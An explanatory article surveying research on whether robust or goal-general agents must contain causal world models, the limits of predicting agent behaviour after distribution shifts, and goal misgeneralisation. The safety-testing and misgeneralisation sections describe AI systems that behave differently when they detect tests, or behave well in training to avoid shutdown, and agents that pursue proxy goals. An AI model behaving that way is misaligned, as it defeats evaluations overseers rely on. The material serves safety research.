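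This suggests that the procedure can tolerate fairly large mistakes in small environments. But the agents were simulated from the true model, so the experiment does not show whether trained systems are robust enough for the procedure to work on them.

### In what sense has the agent learned the model?

Richens and Everitt say that the agent's policies are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Anyone who knew the agent's policy for every shift could answer any question about observations or interventions that they could answer with the causal model. This does not show whether the agent stores a causal model, or where it would store one.

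For example, a weather reporter could contain the rule "if the sensor is hidden, answer 'sun' when q is below 1/6" and similar rules for other shifts. We could calculate from this rule that the chance of sun is 0.6, although that number appears nowhere in the reporter. Storing a causal model and working out each answer from it would probably be more compact, but the theorems do not require the agent to be compact.

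*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an earlier post by the same writer, calls the result behavioural rather than structural for this reason. It compares the result with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility function from choices that satisfy certain axioms. A person who makes such choices need not have a utility function written anywhere in their brain. The post also says that the recovered model depends on which variables the questioner picks. Someone could ask the same language model about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about dietary habits and life expectancy, and recover a different graph each time. Each graph would represent the causal beliefs implied by the language model's answers, expressed in the questioner's terms.

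To find out whether a system stores a model, researchers have to look inside it or make further assumptions. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study in which Li and colleagues examined a GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented the state of the board internally, and when the researchers edited this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the edited board.

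A theoretical approach starts from the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt note that the theorem proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth gives a condition under which an optimal regulator of minimal size must build an internal model. The regulator has to pass its information through a bottleneck, which can force it to use a model.

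The causal model that robustness implies covers interventions but not counterfactuals, so a perfectly robust weather reporter does not need a model that distinguishes a sensor that misfires at random from one that sometimes sticks.

### Decisions that affect the environment

In most reinforcement learning, actions affect the score by changing the environment, which violates the first assumption. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such mediated decisions, because the assumption mainly simplified the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

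An earlier paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, illustrates the method. A decision D affects X, and we want to know whether X affects Y. The agent scores 1 if D matches Y and 0 otherwise. We fix X at 0 and tell the agent that somebody will set Y to 1 with probability q. Its decision changes from 0 to 1 at q = 2/7, so P(Y=0) × 5/7 = 0.5, which gives P(Y=0) = 0.7. When we fix X at 1, the same method gives P(Y=0) = 0.1, so X does affect Y. Fixing X prevents the decision from influencing Y through X, so the calculation is the same as for an unmediated decision.

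This version of the algorithm assumes one decision and one utility, no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel exactly. The decision must still affect the utility directly, in addition to any indirect effects. The questioner must know the scoring rule and the part of the graph immediately around the decision. The agent must respond optimally to every mixture of local interventions.

The algorithm also does not recover the mechanisms of the variables that the decision affects directly. In the example, it recovers how X affects Y but not how D affects X. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what an agent believes its own actions will do.

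We can also use the method when there are several agents. If we fix the other agents' policies, we can treat their decisions as chance variables and query a single robust agent. The later paper gives conditions under which this recovers the full causal model, from which we can calculate the best policies for the other agents. It also applies the results to partially observed sequential problems.

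### Agents that pursue many goals

Another way to test an agent's knowledge is to keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state.

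They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities do not change over time, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state and does not randomise. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

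|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot presses a button that opens a door 90% of the time. We ask it to press the button 100 times and to choose in advance whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. The second goal is more likely to succeed when k is 89 or less, and the first is more likely to succeed when k is 90 or more. If the robot switches goals between k = 89 and k = 90, we can conclude that the door opens about 90% of the time.

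With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.141 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.045 for goals of up to 101 steps. Long goals can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 1,001 steps must have a model with errors of at most 0.042. For rare transitions, however, the error can be large relative to the probability, so the agent may not need to know about them. In experiments, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to pursue longer goals, and the method worked even for agents that strongly violated the assumptions.

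Myopic agents are an exception. If every goal must come true immediately after the agent's first action, even an optimal policy reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. If one button opens the door 90% of the time and another 60%, the agent only has to press the first button. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 20% and 10%.

The weather reporter is also scored immediately, yet the 2024 theorems imply that it must have a model. Known shifts in its environment let us compare the chance of sun with a probability q that we control, and we can find where the two balance from the reporter's switching point. A myopic agent in a fixed environment never has to make such a comparison. With longer goals, the number k plays a similar role to q.

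### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions about goals and observations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to agents that randomise, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. It also gives a case where recovery fails for an agent that does not see the full state. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy might not depend on the transition probabilities.

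*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well at every goal with a limit on its average regret over a specified set of tests. Such results are called selection theorems because they show what structure an agent must have if we select it for good performance. Each test is a bet between two outcomes. If one outcome has a 75% chance, an agent that bets on the other with probability w has a regret of 2w/3, measured as a share of the best possible success rate. A regret limit of 0.02 therefore lets it pick the worse bet at most 3% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, the same limit lets it pick the worse bet about half the time, so we learn little from near-even bets.

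When the agent sees the full state, Nayebi's assumptions about the environment are similar to those of the 2025 theorem. The tests ask whether a transition will occur more than k times in n attempts, for every transition and every k. If the average regret is δ̄, one version of the bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄ + a term proportional to 1/n

The agent can be badly wrong about a few transitions as long as it does well on average. The recovered probabilities describe the effects of actions if choosing an action amounts to an intervention. They do not generally show how parts of the state affect each other at the same moment, and they do not determine counterfactuals.

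Nayebi proves that an agent that does not see the full state must remember whatever it needs to tell apart situations that call for clearly different bets. Suppose the weather reporter initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its sensor has jammed at "no sun", and has to bet on tomorrow's reading. If it has seen "sun" followed by "no sun", it knows that the sensor works, and tomorrow's reading will be "sun" with probability 0.58. After five consecutive readings of "no sun", that probability is only 0.115. The latest reading is the same in both cases, so a reporter that remembered only that reading would have to bet the same way in both and would do badly in one of them.

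The hidden mechanisms may still be impossible to recover, since different mechanisms may lead to the same observations. The result also depends on the tests. If nobody asks the reporter to bet on future readings, the theorem does not imply that it must remember past ones.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

An objection in the first LessWrong post is that a policy oracle is a poor model of an agent, because it receives a description of each shift directly, while real agents have to notice changes through their senses. A co-author of the 2024 paper replied in the comments that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a described one, so an agent that can do so must also have learned a causal model.

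The reply is correct, but it makes the robustness assumption harder to satisfy. Suppose the weather reporter gets a reading of "no sun" and does not know whether its sensor has jammed. It should answer "no sun" if the sensor works and "sun" if the sensor has jammed, but it must follow the same policy in both cases. If it answers "sun" with probability r, its regret is 0.3r with a working sensor and 0.2(1 − r) with a jammed one. The best compromise is r = 0.4, where the regret is 0.12 in both environments. No reporter with only this information can do better in both, however good its causal model is. The theorem still holds for such reporters, but the more shifts they have to infer from poor observations, the less we can learn about them from it.

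Carey also objects that real systems do not adapt to every shift, and that whatever causal knowledge they have may be inaccessible. The second objection matters because Richens and Everitt hope people could extract causal models from capable systems. Such models could help explain a system's decisions, or provide the graphs that causal definitions of harm, deception and incentives require.

To extract a causal model from a system with this method, we would have to describe many artificial shifts, hide some of the system's inputs, and get it to respond as if the shifts were real. We can describe a shift to a language model, but it might misinterpret the description or treat it as false. We would also need to know which variables to ask about and what the system's goal is.

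We would detect some mistakes about the system's goal. Suppose we think a weather reporter tries to be accurate, but it tries to match its sensor instead. We hide the sensor, fix it at "no sun", and make the sun shine with probability q. The reporter answers "no sun" for every q, even when q = 1 and the sun is certainly shining. That answer is wrong under the scoring rule, so we would learn that the theorem does not apply to this reporter, but we would not get a causal model from it.

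Richens and Everitt's paper partly answers the objection that real systems adapt to fewer shifts. Larger regret makes some causal relations impossible to recover, but not all of them, so they expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. They do not prove this in general, but the weather reporter provides an example. Suppose it responds optimally to only one kind of shift, in which somebody fixes its sensor at "no sun". The reporter answers "no sun" when a working sensor reads "no sun", but "sun" when it knows that somebody has fixed the sensor.

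If there are no hidden common causes, these two answers determine the direction of the arrow. If the reading caused the weather, a reading of "no sun" would imply the same chance of sun whether the sensor produced it normally or somebody forced it, so the best answer would be the same in both cases. Since the answers differ, the weather must affect the reading. The answers do not show how accurate the sensor is, and they show only that the chance of sun is at least one half. A reporter could produce them with the rule "if somebody has fixed the sensor, answer 'sun'", which might fail in a cloudier country.

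## Does behaviour in training predict behaviour after a shift?

An agent's responses to enough shifts would reveal its causal model, but developers usually see only how a system behaves in training and in tests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can infer from such data about the agent's decisions in other environments. It assumes that the agent has a subjective model and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. Many models may fit the data but imply different decisions after a shift, so the observer can at best find the range of preferences that these models allow.

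### Grounding and the preference gap

An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct there. For every decision d and all values v of the variables,

P̂_d(v) = P_d(v)

where P_d is the true distribution after decision d and P̂_d is what the agent believes. This is a plausible assumption about a system that has learned by trial and error in that environment. It does not require the agent to have the right causal graph. A weather reporter that thinks the sensor reading causes the weather is still grounded if it knows how often each combination of reading and weather occurs, because its answers affect neither of them.

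The preference gap is how much better the agent expects decision d to be than decision d* after a shift σ, given its observations c:

Δ(d over d*) = Ê[U | c; σ, d] − Ê[U | c; σ, d*]

Utility U lies between 0 and 1 here, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer cannot see the gap but can calculate its lowest value over all models that fit the data. If that value is above zero, the agent will not choose d*.

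Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. With only two decisions, these are the same. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision we rule out is the dangerous one.

### Two models that fit the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Its utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 otherwise. The patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in unobserved ways, such as general fitness.

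| Type | Blood pressure Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

The data show only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI is grounded, so it represents these frequencies exactly.

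Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure, Z, at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. The other three types never had this blood pressure in training, so the AI's model needs an assumption about how they would respond. Here are two possible assumptions.

| Type, with Z fixed at 1 | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
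|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 3 | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 5 | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit all the training data. An AI with model A will choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. If model A is true but the AI has model B, its success rate will be 0.2 instead of 0.8, even though its beliefs about its treatments were perfect in training.

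The data determine which treatments work for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one, so these patients contribute 0.4 to treatment 1's success rate and 0.2 to treatment 0's. The data don't determine what happens to the other 60% once Z is fixed at 1, so each treatment could work for all of them or none.

| | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
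|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 |

The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The first gap is exactly −0.4 in model B, and the second is exactly −0.8 in a model in which only treatment 1 works for types 2, 3 and 5.

Both lower bounds are negative, so we cannot rule out either treatment. The data have still narrowed the gap for treatment 1 from [−1, 1] to [−0.4, 0.8]. The calculation does not assign probabilities to the models, so treatment 1 is not the likelier choice merely because most of that range favours it.

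### When can we rule out a decision?

Theorem 1 gives the general condition for a shift that fixes some variables Z at the values z. Consider an agent that observes c. For each decision d, let m = P_d(c, z) be the share of training cases with both c and z, let r = 1 − P_d(z) be the share without z, and let s be the average utility in the cases with both. The decision's expected utility after the shift is then

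at least s × m / (m + r) and at most (s × m + r) / (m + r)

We can rule out d* if and only if the lower limit for some other decision is above the upper limit for d*. The formulas for these limits use only quantities from the training environment. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, then for any two decisions there are models that fit the data but rank them differently.

The condition is easier to read if the decision does not affect Z and the agent observes nothing except perhaps Z itself. It then becomes

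P(z) × g > 1 − P(z)

where g is how much better d does than d* among training cases that already had Z = z. In the medical example, P(z) is 0.4 and g is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. With the same success rates, we could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had Z = 1.

Since g cannot exceed 1, the condition can hold only if more than half of the training cases already had the value that the shift imposes. A long record of good decisions in cases with other values does not help. If the agent also observes something else about each case, P(c, z) replaces P(z) on the left but not on the right, so predictions about rare situations are even harder.

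Training in several environments can help. Suppose a shift will fix blood pressure Z at 1 and put every patient on a special diet. In ordinary training, 80% of patients have Z = 1 and half of them, chosen at random, are on the diet, so only 40% match the new conditions. If treatment 1 works for all the matching patients and treatment 0 works for half, the lower bound on the gap is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4. In another training environment, everyone is on the diet, so 80% of patients match and the bound is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Because this bound is positive, we can rule out treatment 0.

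Theorem 2 covers environments in which an intervention has already fixed some of the variables that the shift will fix. Its bound can combine the lower limit for one decision from one environment with the upper limit for another decision from a different environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that this bound is never looser than the bound from the unaltered environment alone. The agent must be grounded in every environment used.

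### Shifts that nobody specifies

So far, the agent has known exactly what the shift would do. Suppose we tell the medical AI only that something has changed how patients' blood pressure is determined. Theorem 3 states that we then cannot rule out any decision it might make, whatever the training data.

This is because the AI may have any belief about which patients the shift affects. It might believe that treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4 only when Z = 1 and for type 2 only when Z = 0, and that the shift will reverse the blood pressure of all three types. Treatment 1 would then work for nobody after the shift. In the same model, treatment 0 can work for everybody, which makes the gap −1. Another model that fits the data gives a gap of 1.

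Data on the new population can partly fix this. Suppose the hospital wants to use the AI for older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, compared with 40% of patients in training. Both we and the AI have the 90% figure, but neither has an explanation for the difference in blood pressure. For patients with Z = 1, Theorem 4 gives lower bounds of −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for the reverse.

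We can derive these from the earlier table. If everyone had Z = 1, treatment 1 would fail for at most 60% of people. Even if all of them are among the 90% who have Z = 1, it works for the remaining 30%, a success rate of 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. Treatment 0 would work for at most 80% of people, or 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 of those with Z = 1. The difference is about −0.55.

The theorem's bounds are not always the best possible. For the reverse comparison, the same steps give treatment 0 a success rate of at least 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and treatment 1 a rate of at most 1/0.9, which is more than 1. Capping that rate at 1 improves the bound from −1 to −0.89, but neither bound lets us rule out a treatment.

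### Imperfect agents and proxy goals

Real agents have inaccurate beliefs, make mistakes and may pursue something other than the utility we measure. Bellot and colleagues relax their assumptions one at a time, again using the example where a drug fixes Z at 1.

| Assumption | Lower bound, treatment 1 over 0 | Lower bound, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and pursues the measured utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
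| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Pursues a proxy, α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Pursues a proxy, α = 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's distribution for each treatment can differ from the true one by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, meaning up to 10% of the probability is misplaced. Bellot and colleagues estimated the bounds by sampling distributions at random, which can miss the worst case. Moving 10% of the probability in the least favourable way gives exact bounds of −0.6 and −0.9.

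An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by more than λ, we can rule out a decision only when the lower bound exceeds λ. In the diet example, the bound of 0.2 is enough for an agent with λ = 0.1 but not for one with λ = 0.3.

The last two rows are about an AI that has its own idea of a successful treatment, U*, and maximises that. We assume that when the measured outcome is good, the AI's version is also good with probability at least α:

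P_d(U* = 1 | U = 1, Z = z) ≥ α

This gives lower bounds of 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. The assumption needs to hold only in the training environment, because the bounds already cover the worst possible outcome for the other patients after the shift.

The assumption is too weak to rule out a decision in any example, although these figures look close to the original ones. The bound is always a probability minus 1, so it can never be positive. α doesn't limit how often the AI counts failures as successes. An AI that counted every outcome as a success would satisfy the assumption even at α = 1, and it would have no reason to prefer either treatment. If we also knew that the AI counts at most 10% of failures as successes, the bound for treatment 1 would improve from −0.64 to −0.46. Friedl and colleagues add that this analysis covers only proxies correlated with the intended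 utility, while an agent may acquire a goal unrelated to it after a shift.

### Perceived fairness and harm

An agent with a causal model also has implicit beliefs about whether its decisions are fair or harmful. *Agent Incentives* called a prediction counterfactually fair if changing an applicant's race would not change it. Bellot and colleagues compare expected utilities instead. For people in group z₀, the agent's counterfactual fairness gap is the utility it believes a decision would have had if they had belonged to group z₁, minus the utility it expects the decision to have. They say an agent "intends" to be fair if this gap is zero for every decision and context.

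Suppose a university's AI admits students, and its utility is 1 if a student graduates. Of the admitted students from group z₀, 70% graduate. The AI may believe that all of them would have graduated if they had belonged to the other group, so that the hypothetical graduation rate minus the actual rate is 0.3. It may instead believe that none would have, which makes the difference −0.7. Graduation rates for students in the other group can't show which belief is correct, because those students may differ in other ways.

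In general, the gap can lie anywhere from −E_d[U | z₀, c] to 1 − E_d[U | z₀, c]. Because this range always contains zero and has a width of 1, we can never conclude from behaviour alone that an agent thinks its decision is unfair, or that it thinks the decision is close to fair. Grounding does not help, because it covers the effects of the agent's decisions, not those of group membership.

Under other definitions of fairness, we can learn slightly more from the data. Direct discrimination compares what would happen if everyone were in group z₁ with what would happen if everyone were in group z₀, holding the other variables fixed. Suppose there are no other variables, the groups are the same size, and a decision succeeds for 90% of group z₁ and 30% of group z₀. The difference in success rates in the agent's model then lies between −0.2 and 0.8. Such a range always includes zero, so even a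 large difference in outcomes cannot prove that group membership itself has an effect in the agent's model.

Behaviour is more informative about harm. A decision d harms someone, in the sense used here, if they would have been better off under a default decision d₀. With a utility of 0 or 1, the harm that the agent expects is the probability that d₀ would have worked and d would have failed. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived bounds for probabilities of this form. With experimental data on both decisions, they give

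max{0, E_d₀[U] − E_d[U]} ≤ expected harm of d ≤ min{E_d₀[U], 1 − E_d[U]}

In the medical AI's training environment, choosing treatment 1 when treatment 0 is the default has an expected harm between 0 and 0.4. Choosing treatment 0 when treatment 1 is the default has an expected harm between 0.2 and 0.6. A grounded AI must therefore believe that treatment 0 harms at least a fifth of patients compared with treatment 1.

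The bounds above follow from the definition of harm in Bellot and colleagues' paper, but the formula printed in the paper's Theorem 6 is different. It bounds the probability that both decisions would work. That formula would imply that treatment 1, compared with treatment 0, harms exactly half of the patients with Z = 1, although treatment 1 works for all of them.

*Causality in the Can* (2024) describes how to narrow these bounds by using other measurements that the decision does not affect. If we calculate the harm separately for each level of blood pressure and then average, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.2 for treatment 1, and to between 0.2 and 0.4 for treatment 0.

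### What this means for safety testing

Developers often test a system under one set of conditions and deploy it under another. Theorem 1 implies that good test results do not guarantee a good decision after deployment unless the deployment conditions were already common in the tests. This holds even for an agent with unlimited experience and no mistaken beliefs about the effects of its actions.

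An extreme case is a system that can tell when it is being tested. If every test contains a sign that it is a test, the value "no sign of testing" has probability zero in the data, and the preference gap after deployment can be anything from −1 to 1. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a model's behaviour can depend on signs of testing, passing a finite set of tests does not show whether the model is aligned or only complies when tested. Tests can still find failures, but telling the two cases apart requires information beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

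The bounds also require data on the effects of every decision. If the medical AI always chose treatment 1 in testing, its record would contain no data on the effects of treatment 0. And the formulas assume unlimited data, so a developer with a few hundred test cases would have to allow for sampling error.

In other respects, the bounds may be too pessimistic. They cover every model that fits the data, however contrived, while training may favour simple ones. Bellot and colleagues mention an alternative approach by Bengio and others, which gives each theory a probability and uses these to calculate a probability of harm. Its predictions could be more useful, but they would depend on the initial probabilities. An agent might also follow fixed rules, which could make its behaviour easier to predict. If training had taught the AI never to use treatment 0 on patients who take the second drug,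 we could predict its choice without knowing its preference gap.

### Information that would narrow the bounds

Knowing part of the agent's causal graph can greatly improve predictions of its behaviour after a shift. Suppose the weather reporter's sensor jams at "no sun" and the reporter knows it. The training data alone narrow the reporter's new estimate of the chance of sun only to between 0.06 and 0.64.

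| What we know about the reporter's model | Chance of sun after the jam | Gap for "no sun" over "sun" |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the training data | 0.06 to 0.64 | −0.28 to 0.88 |
| The reading causes the weather, with no hidden common cause | 0.143 | 0.714 |
| The reading does not affect the weather | 0.6 | −0.2 |

In the first row, we cannot predict the reporter's answer. If we learn that its model has no arrow from the reading to the weather, we can predict that the reporter will answer "sun".

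In the medical example, patients' hidden types affect both their blood pressure and their response to treatment. If the AI believed that there was no such hidden cause, it would expect the success rates for patients with Z = 1 to hold for everyone. These are 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, so it would choose treatment 1. A weaker assumption leads to the same choice. Suppose the AI believes that there is no hidden cause once we account for some measured variable, such as whether the patient smokes, and that the training patients with Z = 1 include both smokers and non-smokers. Then it must expect treatment 1 to work for everyone. Treatment 0 can work for at most 80% of patients, so the gap in success rates is at least 20 percentage points.

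The agent's own model must have this structure, and grounding does not guarantee that it does. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent what we know about the structure, but this works only if the agent accepts what we tell it.

Researchers are developing more general ways to use partial knowledge. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete diagrams to tighten bounds on counterfactual quantities, a class that includes the harm measure above. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) train a model to estimate the range of answers to a causal question that are consistent with a dataset and, optionally, some structural assumptions. This could help when nobody has derived a formula.

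The most direct solution would be to find out what the agent's model is. Friedl and colleagues note that this would show which decisions are best from the agent's point of view. For the medical AI, it would be enough to know whether it has model A or model B, but some methods of recovering a model from behaviour would not distinguish the two. For example, Richens and colleagues' method varies the agent's goals in a fixed environment and recovers its beliefs about what its actions do there, which are the same under models A and B.

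We could instead ask the AI which treatment it would choose if a drug fixed Z at 1. Bellot and colleagues leave such questions out of their analysis because a system's answers may not match its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets up a way to check this. It infers a belief from a language model's probability estimates to predict the model's decisions, then infers a belief from the decisions to predict the estimates. It also tests whether the predictions carry over to a subject area that was not used to fit them. For the medical AI, we could similarly check whether its stated beliefs about one drug predict its choices for patients who take another.

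## How can a well-trained agent pursue the wrong goal elsewhere?

An agent with accurate beliefs can still do badly after a shift if it learned the wrong goal in training. Suppose the weather reporter's developers can see the sky while they train it, so they score each answer against the actual weather. The reporter learns to repeat its sensor's reading, which is right 90% of the time, the best any policy could do. But its goal could be either to report the actual weather or to match the sensor. Both goals lead to the same answers while the sensor works.

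Somebody then inverts the sensor, so that it is wrong 90% of the time in either weather, and tells the reporter about the change. A reporter whose goal is to match the weather will contradict the reading and be right 90% of the time. A reporter whose goal is to match the sensor will keep repeating the reading and be right only 10% of the time. Its regret on the developers' objective is 0.8, although it achieves its own goal every time.

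### Ambiguous and divergent goals

Friedl and colleagues define this failure, goal misgeneralisation, in terms of the training objective U and another goal Ũ that the agent may have acquired. A training environment with distributions S is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two have the same set of optimal policies in every one of those distributions:

arg max over π of E_π[U; σ] = arg max over π of E_π[Ũ; σ], for every σ in S

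For the reporter, U is 1 if D = Y, and Ũ is 1 if D = M. If S contains only the working sensor, repeating the reading is the only optimal policy for either goal. If S also contained a jammed sensor, the environment would not be ambiguous, because the best answer for U differs from the best answer for Ũ when the sensor is jammed.

Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under at least one shift, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. An agent misgeneralises its goal on a new set of distributions if it meets two conditions:

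1. On every training distribution, its policy is optimal for U.
2. On the new distributions, its policies are optimal for some other utility function Ũ but very suboptimal for U.

The definition gives no threshold for "very suboptimal". The reporter loses 0.05 by agreeing with the sensor where the chance of sun is 0.05, 0.2 if the sensor jams and 0.8 if somebody inverts it. The last case surely counts and the first probably doesn't, but the middle case is unclear. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) finds a similar gap in an earlier definition from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which formalises goal-directed behaviour but not low reward.

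### Wrong goals and lost capabilities

The second condition is meant to exclude agents that simply stop working. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed its partner skilfully, but repeatedly collected penalties. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its own rewards.

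Friedl and colleagues' second condition does not by itself distinguish a new goal from a malfunction. Suppose the weather reporter crashes and prints "no sun" forever. That behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards printing "no sun", so the crash would count as a new goal. To exclude it, we have to limit which utility functions count as goals.

The two older definitions handle this differently. Shah and colleagues require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it do the task. The reporter with the inverted sensor would meet this requirement if it learned to contradict the readings after a few days of feedback. Langosco and colleagues compare the explanation that the agent pursues some reward with the explanation that it follows a fixed policy without a goal. In a small gridworld, the goal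 explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. This method needs a prior over possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

### The impossibility lemma

Friedl and colleagues prove the following lemma. Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises its goal on some distribution outside S.

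The proof has three steps.

1. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy for Ũ under every shift. Such an agent exists because a policy oracle can be any map from shifts to policies.
2. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent's policy is also optimal for U on every distribution in S. The agent is therefore robustly capable in training, and the strategy may output it.
3. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a shift under which the agent's policy is very suboptimal for U. That shift cannot be in S, where the agent's policies are optimal for U. So the agent misgeneralises its goal there.

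The second step needs only half of the ambiguity condition, namely that every policy optimal for Ũ in training is also optimal for U. The proof would still work if other policies were also optimal for U.

The agent in the proof can have a perfect causal model of its environment, so teaching an agent more about the world does not solve the problem. It may even make some wrong goals harder to detect. Shah and colleagues point out that a system has a reason to behave well in training if it knows its developers would shut it down for misbehaving.

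The lemma shows what training may output, but not how likely that output is. It also relies on a strong assumption, that training could return any capable agent. Under that assumption, if at least one capable agent has a bad goal, training could return that one. The proof shows that ambiguity guarantees such an agent exists. If developers knew that their algorithm always produced reporters that agree with the sunshine, the strategy would not be indifferent between the two kinds of reporter, and the lemma would not apply.

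### The first experiments

Researchers have produced goal misgeneralisation in several small tasks. The first three in this table come from Langosco and colleagues and the other two from Shah and colleagues.

| Task | Training or examples | Test | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
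| Maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Keys and chests, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect all the keys |
| Monster Gridworld, with a reward for apples | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Episodes of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters |
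| Arithmetic with the language model Gopher | Ten examples, each with two unknowns | No unknowns | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" |

More varied training often helped. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. But in Monster Gridworld, agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. In the maze, when the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

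It can be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of each level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it in all 114 trials where it got that far. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to standing beside the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

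These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but most of the examples were designed to produce it, so they provide little evidence of how common it is.

### Are real learning algorithms indifferent?

Learning algorithms usually favour some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape.

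*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies such preferences on a larger scale. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes to reach either one target object or two in sequence. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. They gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 90% of the pairs held back for testing. This consistency suggests that training does not leave behaviour in new situations to chance.

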